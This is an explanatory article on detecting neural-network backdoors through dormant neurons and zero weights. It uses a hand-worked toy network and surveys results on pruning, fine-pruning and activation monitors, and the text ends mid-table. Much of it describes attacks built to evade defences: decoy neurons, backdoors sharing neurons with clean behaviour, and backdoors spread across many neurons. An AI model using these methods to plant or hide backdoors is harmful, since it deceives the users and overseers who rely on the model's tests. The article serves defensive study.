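# Dormant neurons and zero weights as signs of backdoors in neural networks: what these checks can and cannot show

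## Backdoors, activations and what it means for a neuron to be dormant

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a set phrase in a text. On clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect. The defender does not know the trigger, so many defences look for signs of the backdoor inside the network. Some look for neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and others look for unusual zeros among the network's stored numbers. Both searches are based on the idea that a backdoor sits in parts of the network that are not used for clean inputs.

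In the standard example of a backdoor, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector of US traffic signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small yellow square was present. The detector misread 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

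Nearly every experiment on backdoors reports clean accuracy, attack success rate, or both. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. An attacker needs both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because a user who tests the model will test it on clean data. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes lowered it, so an accuracy test on clean images cannot catch such a backdoor.

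### How a backdoor gets in

The first way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. An attacker contributes examples that contain the trigger, often with false labels, and an honest developer unknowingly trains on them. *SCR* (2026), a paper on finding such examples, assumes an attacker who can alter some of the images and sometimes their labels but has no control over the model or the training. Such an attacker has at most an indirect influence on which neurons carry the backdoor.

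A dishonest trainer has far more power. In the outsourcing scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user sends a dataset and a description of the network to an outside firm, which returns the trained parameters. The user measures the model's accuracy on data the firm has never seen and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed level. As long as the model meets that level, the firm can do anything, including adding data, changing the training procedure or setting the parameters by hand. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) deliberately assumed the same attacker in *Fine-Pruning*. They reasoned that a weak attacker is enough to demonstrate a danger, but that a proposed defence should be tested against a strong one.

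The attacker may also start from a trained model. A checkpoint is the file or files that hold the model's weights, and anyone who can change them can change the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes such tampering as model poisoning, and its definition includes models that reach the user through a supply chain. A user who downloads a checkpoint and adapts it to a new task may keep the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, after the same retraining, scored 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% on images with the trigger.

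Backdoors can also be built into a network's architecture, which neuron and weight checks were never meant to cover. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) describe attacks that change how the network is connected, for instance by adding a branch that does nothing until the trigger appears. They report an experiment in which one such backdoor kept a 96.2% attack success rate after all the weights were wiped and the network was retrained on clean data, while the rate for an ordinary backdoor fell below 2%.

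It is uncertain how often backdoors occur outside the laboratory. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, states that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. The programme tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is somewhat reassuring, though the detectors may have missed some backdoors.

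### What the defender has to work with

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes defenders who train a model, and can inspect its training data, from those who receive it and have only the finished parameters. Checks for dormant neurons and odd weights are mostly for recipients, whose situation researchers have studied most. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training. TrojAI also focused on models received after training, because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and never see the training data.

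The recipient holds the model and can usually read its weights. A customer who can only query someone else's model sees neither weights nor activations, and so cannot run these checks. The recipient also has some clean data. Abad and colleagues call a clean hold-out set a standard assumption of the field, but they object to defences that require a clean copy of the original training data, which people who download a public model rarely have. It is more reasonable to require fresh data of the same general kind.

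A reference model, meaning a trusted clean version of the same model for comparison, is much rarer. Many defences need extra models, which can be prohibitively expensive to train for large networks. This matters when judging a model by its weights alone, because Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models and where reference sets were available.

The defender never has the trigger, so they cannot measure the attack success rate or tell whether a change to the model has worked. Liu and colleagues found this problem with their own method, which removes neurons one after another. The backdoor stops working at some point, but the defender cannot see when. Usually the defender does not even know whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker, however, may know the defence and design the backdoor to avoid it. Researchers had considered such an adaptive attacker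 for only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. With the most common function in the early backdoor papers, the formula is

a = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is the bias, and ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The result a is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs.

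ReLU allows a neuron to output exactly zero. A neuron with a bias of −0.5 does so until its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.5, and a neuron with a very negative bias may do so for every input. A neuron can therefore output zero on a long series of clean inputs and still respond to one particular pattern.

Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of their sign detector over clean images and again over triggered ones. They found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved the same either way. In their digit network, they also found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. The sign detector had no such filters, so the backdoor left traces in different places in two networks from the same laboratory. Liu and colleagues also found neurons that stayed silent until the trigger appeared,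 in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser. They took this as evidence that backdoors use a network's spare capacity, and proposed removing such neurons, which is called pruning.

### A toy network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what a defender can and cannot see. It has three inputs. The first two, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1, and the network's honest job is to report which is larger: A for x1, B for x2. The third input, x3, is 0 on clean data and 1 when the trigger is present. There are four hidden neurons:

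- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − 0.5)
- h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

The score for A is h1, the score for B is h2 + 4·h3, and the higher score wins.

When x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.2 and the trigger is absent, h1 is 0.7 and the other neurons are at zero, so A scores 0.7 and B scores 0. With the trigger, h3 rises to 0.5 and adds 2 to the score for B, so B scores 2 and A still scores 0.7. B scores higher for every input with the trigger, because the score for A can never exceed 1 and the trigger raises the score for B to at least 2. The chain from x3 through h3 to B is the backdoor path, the route by which the trigger affects the output.

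The neuron h4 is not involved in this. The sum of x1 and x2 is at most 2, so the total inside h4 is at most −1, with or without the trigger. No valid input activates h4, so it is a dead neuron.

| Neuron | Incoming weights and bias | Outgoing weight | Average activation on clean data | Activation with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1: 1, x2: −1, bias 0 | 1 to A | 1/6 | same as on clean data |
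| h2 | x1: −1, x2: 1, bias 0 | 1 to B | 1/6 | same as on clean data |
| h3 | x3: 1, bias −0.5 | 4 to B | 0 | 0.5 |
| h4 | x1: 1, x2: 1, bias −3 | none | 0 | 0 |

(The averages suppose that x1 and x2 take all values between 0 and 1 equally often.)

h3 and h4 both output zero on every clean input, so clean data cannot show that h3 is the backdoor and h4 is dead. Only the last column distinguishes them, and the defender needs the trigger to fill it in. In a network this small, the defender could also read the weights and notice that h4 feeds neither score, but a dead neuron can have nonzero outgoing weights. If h4 had an outgoing weight of 4 to B, it would still be dead, and the network would give exactly the same answers on every valid input.

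### Four things people call dormant

A dormant neuron, in the plain sense, is one whose activation is zero or close to zero on the clean inputs tested. Researchers use the term more loosely, and at least four properties are called dormancy or confused with it.

Under the strictest definition, a neuron is dormant if its activation is exactly zero on every clean input tested. Liu and colleagues use this definition, with dormant meaning that the neuron's output equals zero. Whether a neuron is dormant therefore depends on the test set as well as the neuron. In the toy network, h1 is zero whenever x2 is the larger input, so a defender with only a handful of clean examples, in which x2 is always larger, would classify h1 as dormant even though half of the network's computation on clean inputs goes through it.

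A low average activation is a weaker condition, and it is what most methods actually measure. Liu and colleagues themselves rank neurons by average activation when they come to prune, so their paper uses two meanings at once. *ATAAT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that control robots, counts a neuron as dormant if the average size of its activation on a set of probe inputs is below a fixed threshold. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a relative measure:

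s = (average size of the neuron's activation) ÷ (mean of that average over all neurons in its layer)

A neuron is dormant at threshold τ if s is no greater than τ, and setting τ to zero gives the strict definition. However, an average doesn't show how a neuron's activity is spread across inputs. A neuron that always outputs 0.001 has the same average as one that outputs 1 on a single input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, and the second may be handling a rare but legitimate case.

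Sokar and colleagues saw no change in performance when they removed neurons as they fell dormant during training. They were studying why networks that learn by trial and reward gradually lose their ability to learn. In this test, they used the strict threshold of zero, so a neuron counted as dormant only if it had no activation. They acknowledged that neurons with low but non-zero activation could in theory still affect what the network computes.

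In the toy network, for example, dividing the incoming weights of h1 by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 leaves every answer the same. But the average activation of h1 drops from 1/6 to 1/600, and its relative score s drops from 2 to about 0.04. That makes h1 dormant under the threshold of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues used in most of their main experiments. Yet removing h1 makes both output scores zero whenever x1 is larger, so half of all clean inputs no longer get an answer.

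A neuron can also be active without affecting the network's output. Sokar and colleagues revive a dormant neuron by giving it new incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. Just afterwards, the neuron may fire strongly, but removing it would not change the output.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Removing h3 from the toy network changes no answers on clean inputs, but it changes the answer from B back to A on every triggered input where x1 is larger. A defender who measures the effect of removal only on clean data will find no effect for either h3 or h4.

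The link between low activation and low importance is even weaker outside simple ReLU networks. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared activations with gradients, which measure how strongly the training error responds to a small change in a neuron's output. In a newer type of network that was learning to make a simulated dog walk, an activation-based method picked out many neurons with low output but high gradients. The researchers attribute this to three features of modern designs: branches that merge before the output is measured, normalisation steps that rescale whole layers, and activation functions for which a value near zero does not mean "off". Most large language models use activation functions of this kind. The researchers studied neurons' capacity to learn and did not test backdoors,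 but their warning against reading too much into a small activation also applies to backdoor detection.

*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter term, "silent", for neurons with zero activation and zero gradient. This criterion would not help with the toy network if the defender takes the gradient with respect to the incoming weights. On clean data, slightly changing the incoming weights of h3 or h4 leaves that neuron's output at zero, so the gradients for both neurons are zero too.

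Unlike low activity, small weights can be found in the checkpoint without running the model. A zero-weight check searches the checkpoint for zeros in unusual numbers or places. However, the size of a neuron's weights may not match its activity. The dead neuron h4 has incoming weights of 1, as large as those of h1, but its bias keeps it inactive. The rescaled h1 has tiny incoming weights yet performs half the computation. Zeros also have innocent causes, including the method Sokar and colleagues use to revive dormant neurons and the design of convolutional networks, which connect each neuron only to its neighbours. The backdoor neuron, h3, has an outgoing weight of 4, the largest in the original toy network, so a defender who searched for neurons with no outgoing weight would flag h4 and miss the backdoor.

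## Finding and removing neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their traffic-sign detector that activated only when a trigger was present. This was the first evidence that dormant neurons were worth examining. If backdoors generally depend on such neurons, a defender can find and remove the neurons without knowing the trigger. The backdoor should then stop working, and the network should handle clean inputs about as well as before.

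A neuron that fires whenever the trigger appears need not be part of the backdoor, but Gu and colleagues had some evidence that these neurons were. The neurons still fired on triggered images after the researchers retrained the detector's last layers on Swedish signs. Amplifying them cut accuracy on triggered Swedish signs by as much as half, to 30.8%. It also cut accuracy on clean signs, but only by about a fifth, to 59.4%. This difference is roughly what one would expect if the neurons were part of the backdoor.

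Liu and colleagues base their spare-capacity explanation on the fact that a network that learns a backdoor without losing clean accuracy must have had more capacity than its intended task needed. Engineers pruning networks to reduce computation had already found that they could remove a significant fraction of the neurons without losing accuracy. Spare capacity gives a network room for a backdoor, but training won't necessarily put the backdoor in the idle neurons, and an attacker can arrange for it not to. The claim that backdoors sit in idle neurons rests on observations of a few particular networks.

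### The pruning procedure

Liu and colleagues turned the observation into a defence that needs only clean data and the ability to run the model:

1. Run the network on a set of clean inputs and record the activation of every neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Average each neuron's activations over the whole set.
3. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then measure accuracy on clean data again.
4. Remove the neuron with the next lowest average, and carry on until clean accuracy has fallen below a limit set in advance.

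For N clean inputs x₁ to x_N, the average in step 2 is

ā = (a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(x_N)) ÷ N

In a convolutional layer, Liu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, the group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Pruning one therefore removes that filter's output everywhere. The procedure takes little compute because the defender only has to run the model on clean inputs, without any training.

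Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, reasoning that later layers encode features sparsely, with each feature in a few neurons, so removing a neuron there affects the network more. The sign detector of Gu and colleagues supports this choice. It had no first-layer filters for the trigger, which they thought was partly because the signs, and so the triggers on them, appeared at many sizes and angles. They suggested that the network built up its trigger detector over several layers. A defender who pruned the first layer of that network might have found nothing to remove.

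Another reason to prune a late layer is that, in a network whose layers form a single chain, the trigger's effect must pass through the last convolutional layer to reach the output, wherever the backdoor path begins. The defender can then cut the path at that layer without tracing it, as long as the neurons carrying it there are dormant on clean data.

### Pruning the toy network

The toy network from the previous section shows how the procedure works. Suppose the defender has four clean inputs, written as (x1, x2, x3): (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0). The correct answer is A for the first two and B for the others. The four hidden neurons respond as follows:

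| Clean input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The backdoor neuron h3 and the dead neuron h4 tie for last place, so the defender removes one of them first, then the other, and then h2. If h4 happens to go first, the results are these:

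| Neurons removed | Clean inputs answered correctly | Triggered inputs that wrongly give B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| h4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| h4, h3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| h4, h3, h2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

(The triggered inputs are the two whose correct answer is A, with x3 changed from 0 to 1.)

Removing h4 changes nothing. Removing h3 disables the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Removing h2 leaves both scores at zero on the two clean inputs whose answer should be B, so the defender puts h2 back and stops. The remaining neurons, h1 and h2, are the ones that perform the network's intended task.

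Liu and colleagues saw roughly the same sequence in real networks. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which leaves clean accuracy and attack success unchanged. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, and attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Eventually it removes neurons the network needs for clean inputs, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops pruning.

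The defender, however, sees only the middle column of the table, which is "4 of 4" both when the backdoor works and when it is gone. A cautious defender who removed h4, saw no loss of accuracy and stopped there would leave the backdoor in place. Pruning therefore continues until clean accuracy begins to fall. The fall shows only that pruning has reached neurons the network needs for clean inputs. It does not show that the backdoor is gone, so the defender has to assume that the backdoor neurons were pruned earlier.

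The position of h3 in that order matters more than whether its average is exactly zero. If h3 averaged 0.1 on clean data, the defender would still remove it before h2. If it averaged 0.25, the defender would remove h2 first and probably stop there, leaving the backdoor intact.

### The 2018 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoored networks, reproducing attacks that other researchers had published. The face recogniser identified 1,283 people from 100 images each, with a tenth held back for testing. The speech recogniser identified spoken digits, with 3,000 recordings for training and 1,684 for testing. The sign detector sorted US traffic signs into three classes, with 1,724 images for testing. The researchers knew each trigger, so they could plot attack success against the number of neurons removed.

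| Network | Trigger | Intended effect | Clean accuracy before pruning | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | a particular pair of sunglasses | the wearer is taken for one chosen person | 97.8% | 99% | 0% |
| Speech | a noise pattern | each digit is taken for the next (9 for 0) | 99% | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | a Post-it note | the sign gets any wrong label | 85% | 98% | 35% |

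The last column gives the result when pruning stopped after clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. (The paper's figures for attack success before pruning differ by about a point from one passage to another. These are the ones it compares with the results of pruning.)

In all three networks, attack success stayed high until the researchers had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network, and then fell sharply. In a layer with 256 channels, such as the speech recogniser's last convolutional layer, that range is about 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level when attack success fell. The defence relies on this gap because the defender stops pruning when clean accuracy drops, well after the backdoor has failed.

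These results are good for such a simple method, but only the face backdoor disappeared completely. The 35% for traffic signs needs some care, because that attack aimed at any wrong label and Liu and colleagues measured its success differently:

attack success = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs ÷ accuracy on clean signs)

By this measure, 35% means that the pruned detector was 65% as accurate on signs with the note as on signs without it. Some of that loss may not come from the backdoor, since a sticker can also make a detector with no backdoor less accurate. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, such a detector scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with a yellow square, which the same formula would count as an "attack success" of about 9%. Even a perfect repair might not bring the figure to zero, though 35% is well above what the sticker alone seems likely to cause.

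The 4% limit is a judgement about how much accuracy the user can give up. A stricter limit may end the pruning while the backdoor still works, and a looser one damages the model more. The limit is also crude when the defender has few clean inputs. With 100 inputs, five extra mistakes exceed it.

A year later, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* that the trigger greatly raised the highest activations in the last convolutional layer of a German traffic-sign classifier. They therefore removed neurons with unusually high peak activations instead of those with low average activations. Attack success fell from 81.6% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. Pruning more neurons reduced attack success only to 43.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 91.4%. A strong response to the trigger was a usable clue in that network, but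 removing the neurons that showed it left much of the backdoor working.

### How pruning fares on recent attacks

Researchers still use the 2018 method as a standard baseline for new defences. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for example, applies it to models that describe images or answer questions about them. It ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data and prunes the largest share of the least active ones, between 10% and 95%, that reduces clean performance by no more than 2.5%. It then fine-tunes what is left. Fine-tuning can itself change how well a backdoor works, so only tests that stop after pruning show what removing dormant neurons achieves. In most such tests since 2025, pruning has performed poorly.

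The test closest to the original experiments comes from Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*. They studied spiking networks, whose neurons send out pulses over time, and used a neuron's average firing rate as its activation. They measured these rates on 2,000 clean recordings, then pruned the neurons with the lowest rates first and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points, much as Liu and colleagues had done. Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations of dataset and network, and fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points in the other three. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed so much that Riaño and colleagues do not count the two largest falls as a consistent benefit.

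Their explanation is that the attacker changed only the training data and kept the labels true, so the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean inputs also use. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoors through training data, though with false labels, and still found dedicated neurons. The kind of trigger may matter as well. A yellow square adds something new to the image, whereas the trigger in *Temporal Poisoning* changes only the timing of events already in the recording, which may leave less for a separate group of neurons to specialise in.

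*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on three object detectors, which locate and label several things in one image. The defences used about 5% of the clean training data. After pruning alone, the median attack success was 96.7% on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and 87.0% on MTSD, a collection of traffic-sign images. The pruned detectors also kept only 72.1% of their clean performance on Pascal VOC. The paper's proposed defence reduced median attack success to 16.3% on Pascal VOC and 3.7% on MTSD.

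Pruning more aggressively did not help. Attack success fell below 50% only at pruning thresholds above 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on the detector, and by then clean performance had collapsed. The detectors also did not recover the correct labels for objects with the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the attack failed because the detector as a whole was failing. Some of the backdoors made objects disappear from the detector's output, and pruning steadily increased their success rate. These attacks count as successful whenever the detector misses the object, and a detector with fewer working neurons misses more objects.

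Two papers that introduce new attacks on image classifiers report that pruning dormant neurons also lowers clean accuracy. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) pruned these neurons step by step and found that attack success always fell by less than clean accuracy. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) studies a backdoor that becomes active only after the model's owner has made the model forget some of its training data. Once the backdoor was active, attack success dropped clearly only after many neurons were removed, and clean accuracy dropped substantially with it. The 2018 backdoors also survived until at least two thirds of the layer had been removed, but clean accuracy held up long enough for defenders to prune that far, unlike with these newer attacks.

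A more favourable set of figures comes from an earlier benchmark of image classifiers. In 288 test cases, covering eight attacks, four network designs and three datasets, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, compared the 2018 method with newer ones:

| Clean images per class | Median attack success after the 2018 method | Median loss of clean accuracy | Best median attack success among five later pruning methods |
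|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% | 3.2% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 6.2% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 12.4% | 0.4% | 16.7% |

The 2018 method reduced attack success more than all five later pruning methods at every amount of clean data. Only Dunnett and colleagues' new pruning method beat it, with median attack success between 4.2% and 5.6%. An earlier survey by the same group also found that newer pruning methods rarely improve on the 2018 method consistently. More clean data did not always lower attack success. The median was lowest with 10 images per class, which may be partly because the method also lost the most accuracy there.

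We cannot credit these figures to pruning alone, because the method, which the benchmark lists among the pruning defences, ends with fine-tuning in its published 2018 form. The method was also weak at restoring correct answers on triggered inputs, which these medians don't measure. On the scale Dunnett and colleagues used for this, where zero is best, its median was 66.5 with two clean images per class and still 36.7 with a hundred. Removing h3 from the toy network restores the right answer immediately because h1 was already computing it. In a real network, a defence may stop the attack from producing the attacker's label without restoring the correct one.

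All of these comparisons come from papers that present a new attack or defence, so the researchers had little reason to tune pruning as well as they could. But pruning failed in several kinds of network and under different stopping rules, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain every failure.

Choosing neurons by a better criterion may not be enough either. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how the trigger changes activations and uses that estimate, instead of silence on clean data, to decide which neurons to prune. After pruning, the attack success rate was still 69.89% for one backdoor in a classifier of small everyday images and 56.08% for another in a classifier of German traffic signs. The estimates may have missed some of the neurons involved, or the backdoors may have shared neurons with normal behaviour. If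 neurons were shared, no ranking would let a defender remove the whole backdoor without losing clean accuracy.

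## Backdoors that share neurons with normal behaviour

A trigger can change a network's output only by changing some of its activations. Some backdoors do this through neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, but Liu and colleagues described two ways a backdoor can work without them. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a neuron that clean inputs activate moderately can carry the trigger's effect by firing much more strongly when the trigger is present. A trigger can also suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. In both cases the neurons involved are active on clean data, so a defender who removes the least active neurons first reaches them late or not at all.

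### A shared neuron in the toy network

Two changes to the toy network show how this works. The neuron h2, which reports that x2 is larger, now also responds to the trigger. The old trigger detector, h3, becomes a second dead neuron:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 + 3·x3)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)
- h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

The scores are still h1 for A and h2 + 4·h3 for B. The new h3 can never fire, for the same reason as h4.

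On a clean input x3 is 0, so the new term is 0 and h2 has the same value as in a network without the backdoor. With the trigger, h2 is at least 2, because x2 − x1 is never below −1. The score for A is still at most 1, so B has the higher score on every triggered input. For example, when x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, the scores without the trigger are 0.8 for A and 0 for B, and the trigger raises the score for B to 2.2.

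On the four clean inputs from the previous section, the average activations are 0.3 for h1, 0.2 for h2 and 0 for the other two. The original backdoored network had the same averages, and so would an honest network with two dead neurons. In fact, the three networks have identical activations on every possible clean input, so no statistic that a defender computes from clean activations can tell them apart. Pruning the new network in the usual order gives these results:

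| Neurons removed | Clean inputs answered correctly | Triggered inputs that wrongly give B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| h4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| h4, h3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| h4, h3, h2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

The defender sees only the middle column, which is the same as it was for the original backdoor. Removing h3 had already disabled the original backdoor by the time accuracy fell. The new backdoor works until the defender removes h2, but without h2 the network can no longer output B at all, so the defender puts h2 back, which also restores the backdoor.

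Even a defender who had the trigger could not repair the network by pruning. Adding the trigger to the four clean inputs changes h2 by 2.7 on average and changes no other neuron, so the defender could easily identify h2. But the network needs h2 for class B, so the defender would have to keep the neuron and change the weight that connects it to x3.

A backdoor that suppresses a neuron can be just as simple. Suppose we take a version of the network without a backdoor and change h1 to ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3). Nothing changes on clean inputs. With the trigger, the input to the ReLU can't rise above zero, so h1 outputs zero and the network can never output A. A search for neurons that the trigger activates would therefore find none.

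### The pruning-aware attack

Liu and colleagues found this problem by attacking their own defence, pruning. It had worked well on their three backdoored networks, so they tested whether a dishonest trainer who expected it could make clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. This "pruning-aware attack" succeeded in all three networks. A small set of neurons handles both kinds of input, and the rest of the layer stays silent on both. The silent neurons act as decoys, because the defender prunes them first, which doesn't reduce accuracy but leaves the backdoor intact.

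In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, a larger share than with the ordinary backdoor. In the corresponding layer of the speech recogniser, about 15% of the neurons were active, or roughly 38 of the 256 channels, and the other 218 or so were decoys. In the traffic-sign detector, about 3% were active.

Without pruning, clean accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than with the ordinary backdoors, so a user would have noticed little. Only the attack on traffic signs became noticeably less reliable, as its success rate fell from 99% to 90%.

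| Network | Clean accuracy before pruning | Attack success before pruning | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 97.4% | 99.8% | clean accuracy was below 23% by the time attack success fell |
| Speech | 98.8% | 78% | both fell gradually; reducing attack success to 13% cost 55% of clean accuracy |
| Traffic signs | 82.0% | 89.9% | clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high |

The speech result is the easiest to compare with the earlier experiments, in which pruning reduced attack success to the same 13% with a 4% loss of accuracy. The face result is worse for the defender because it is misleading. Pruning the first neurons doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but then accuracy starts to drop, and a defender who will accept at most a 4% loss stops there. The defender saw the same pattern when pruning the ordinary backdoor, but that backdoor had stopped working by this point.

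These results also weaken the spare-capacity explanation. The face recogniser had many idle neurons, yet the backdoor and the recognition of faces both fitted into about 16% of the layer. A large number of dormant neurons is not a sign of tampering either, because the decoys would have the same weights and be dormant in an honestly trained network too.

The attack requires full control of training, and Liu and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks with ReLU neurons. To defend against it, they proposed fine-pruning, which adds training on clean data after pruning.

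Neurons can also end up shared when the attacker has no such control, and Riaño and colleagues attribute the failures of pruning on their spiking networks to this sharing. Their trigger changes the timing of events but not the number at each pixel, so any defence that adds up events over time before examining them gets identical data with and without the trigger. At least one version of the trigger reached 100% attack success in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, though in three of the six the attack also noticeably reduced clean accuracy. Counting the events in each time step did detect the triggers, but this check examines the recordings rather than the network, so a search for silent neurons would not have found the same evidence.

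### Newer defences and adaptive attackers

Since 2018, researchers have trained models to hide the differences between clean and triggered activations. These models are a harder test for a defence than the backdoors in the early papers, and several recent evaluations include them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that pruned by peak activation in 2019, ran the broadest test. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, they tested 12 known attacks against 17 defences. On a classifier of small everyday images, seven of the attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time after fine-pruning. Three newer pruning methods, which look for signs other than inactivity, left only one or two attacks above that level. Fine-pruning reduced attack success to 0.03% for a backdoor that runs through a single neuron in each layer, but left it at almost 100% for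 one whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the whole image.

To see why, Xu and colleagues measured how much the trigger changes each neuron:

change = average over clean inputs x of ‖a(x) − a(x with trigger)‖

In a convolutional layer, a(x) is the whole output of a channel, and the bars stand for the size of the difference. The same calculation gave 2.7 for h2 in the toy network, and it requires the trigger. Xu and colleagues could disable the backdoor in ten of the known attacks, while keeping good accuracy on clean data, by removing the neurons that changed most. Those ten include six of the seven attacks that survived fine-pruning. In these six cases, the network had neurons that a defender could safely remove, but fine-pruning did not select them, most likely because they were too active on clean data.

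Backdoors share neurons with normal behaviour to varying degrees. A backdoor neuron may be active on clean inputs without being essential for processing them, in which case a better criterion than dormancy can find it. Each of the 12 attacks in the comparison, including those designed to hide in the activations, failed against at least one of the nine pruning and fine-tuning methods.

Xu and colleagues then built an attack that avoids this weakness by spreading the backdoor over many neurons, so that none of them stands out. It kept at least 84% attack success after each of the four pruning methods, while clean accuracy stayed above 91%. Removing neurons reduced clean accuracy even when the researchers used the trigger to choose them. The most successful of five methods for deciding whether a model has a backdoor flagged only 5 of 20 models. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer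 Vision Domain* (2025) lists this kind of spreading among the general limits of activation checks, along with triggered examples that imitate the activation statistics of clean ones. Like the pruning-aware attack, the new attack assumes a dishonest trainer, which a user who downloads a finished model cannot rule out.

Other defences examine each input as the model processes it, so unlike pruning, they have access to triggered inputs. In the modified toy network, h2 is at most 1 on clean inputs and at least 2 on triggered ones. No test on clean data reveals this difference, but monitoring h2 during use would catch the first triggered input.

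*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind designed to withstand adaptive attacks. It builds on TED, a detector that members of the same group published in 2024. At each layer, TED ranks known clean inputs by how closely their activations resemble those of the new input, and records the rank of the first one from the predicted class. For an ordinary picture of a cat, another cat should rank near the top in every layer. A picture of a dog with a trigger that makes the network answer "cat" resembles other dogs in the early layers and cats only in later ones, so its sequence of ranks looks unusual. Adaptive attacks can make that sequence look more normal, so TED-LaST compares each input only with clean inputs of the predicted class and gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well.

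Mo and colleagues tested it on two published attacks designed to make triggered inputs look ordinary inside the network. They also tested SCAn, an older method that examines how activations are distributed within each class. The F1 scores below combine the share of triggered inputs that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Images | Attack | SCAn | TED | TED-LaST |
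|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Adap-Blend | no correct alarms | 69.4 | 93.7 |
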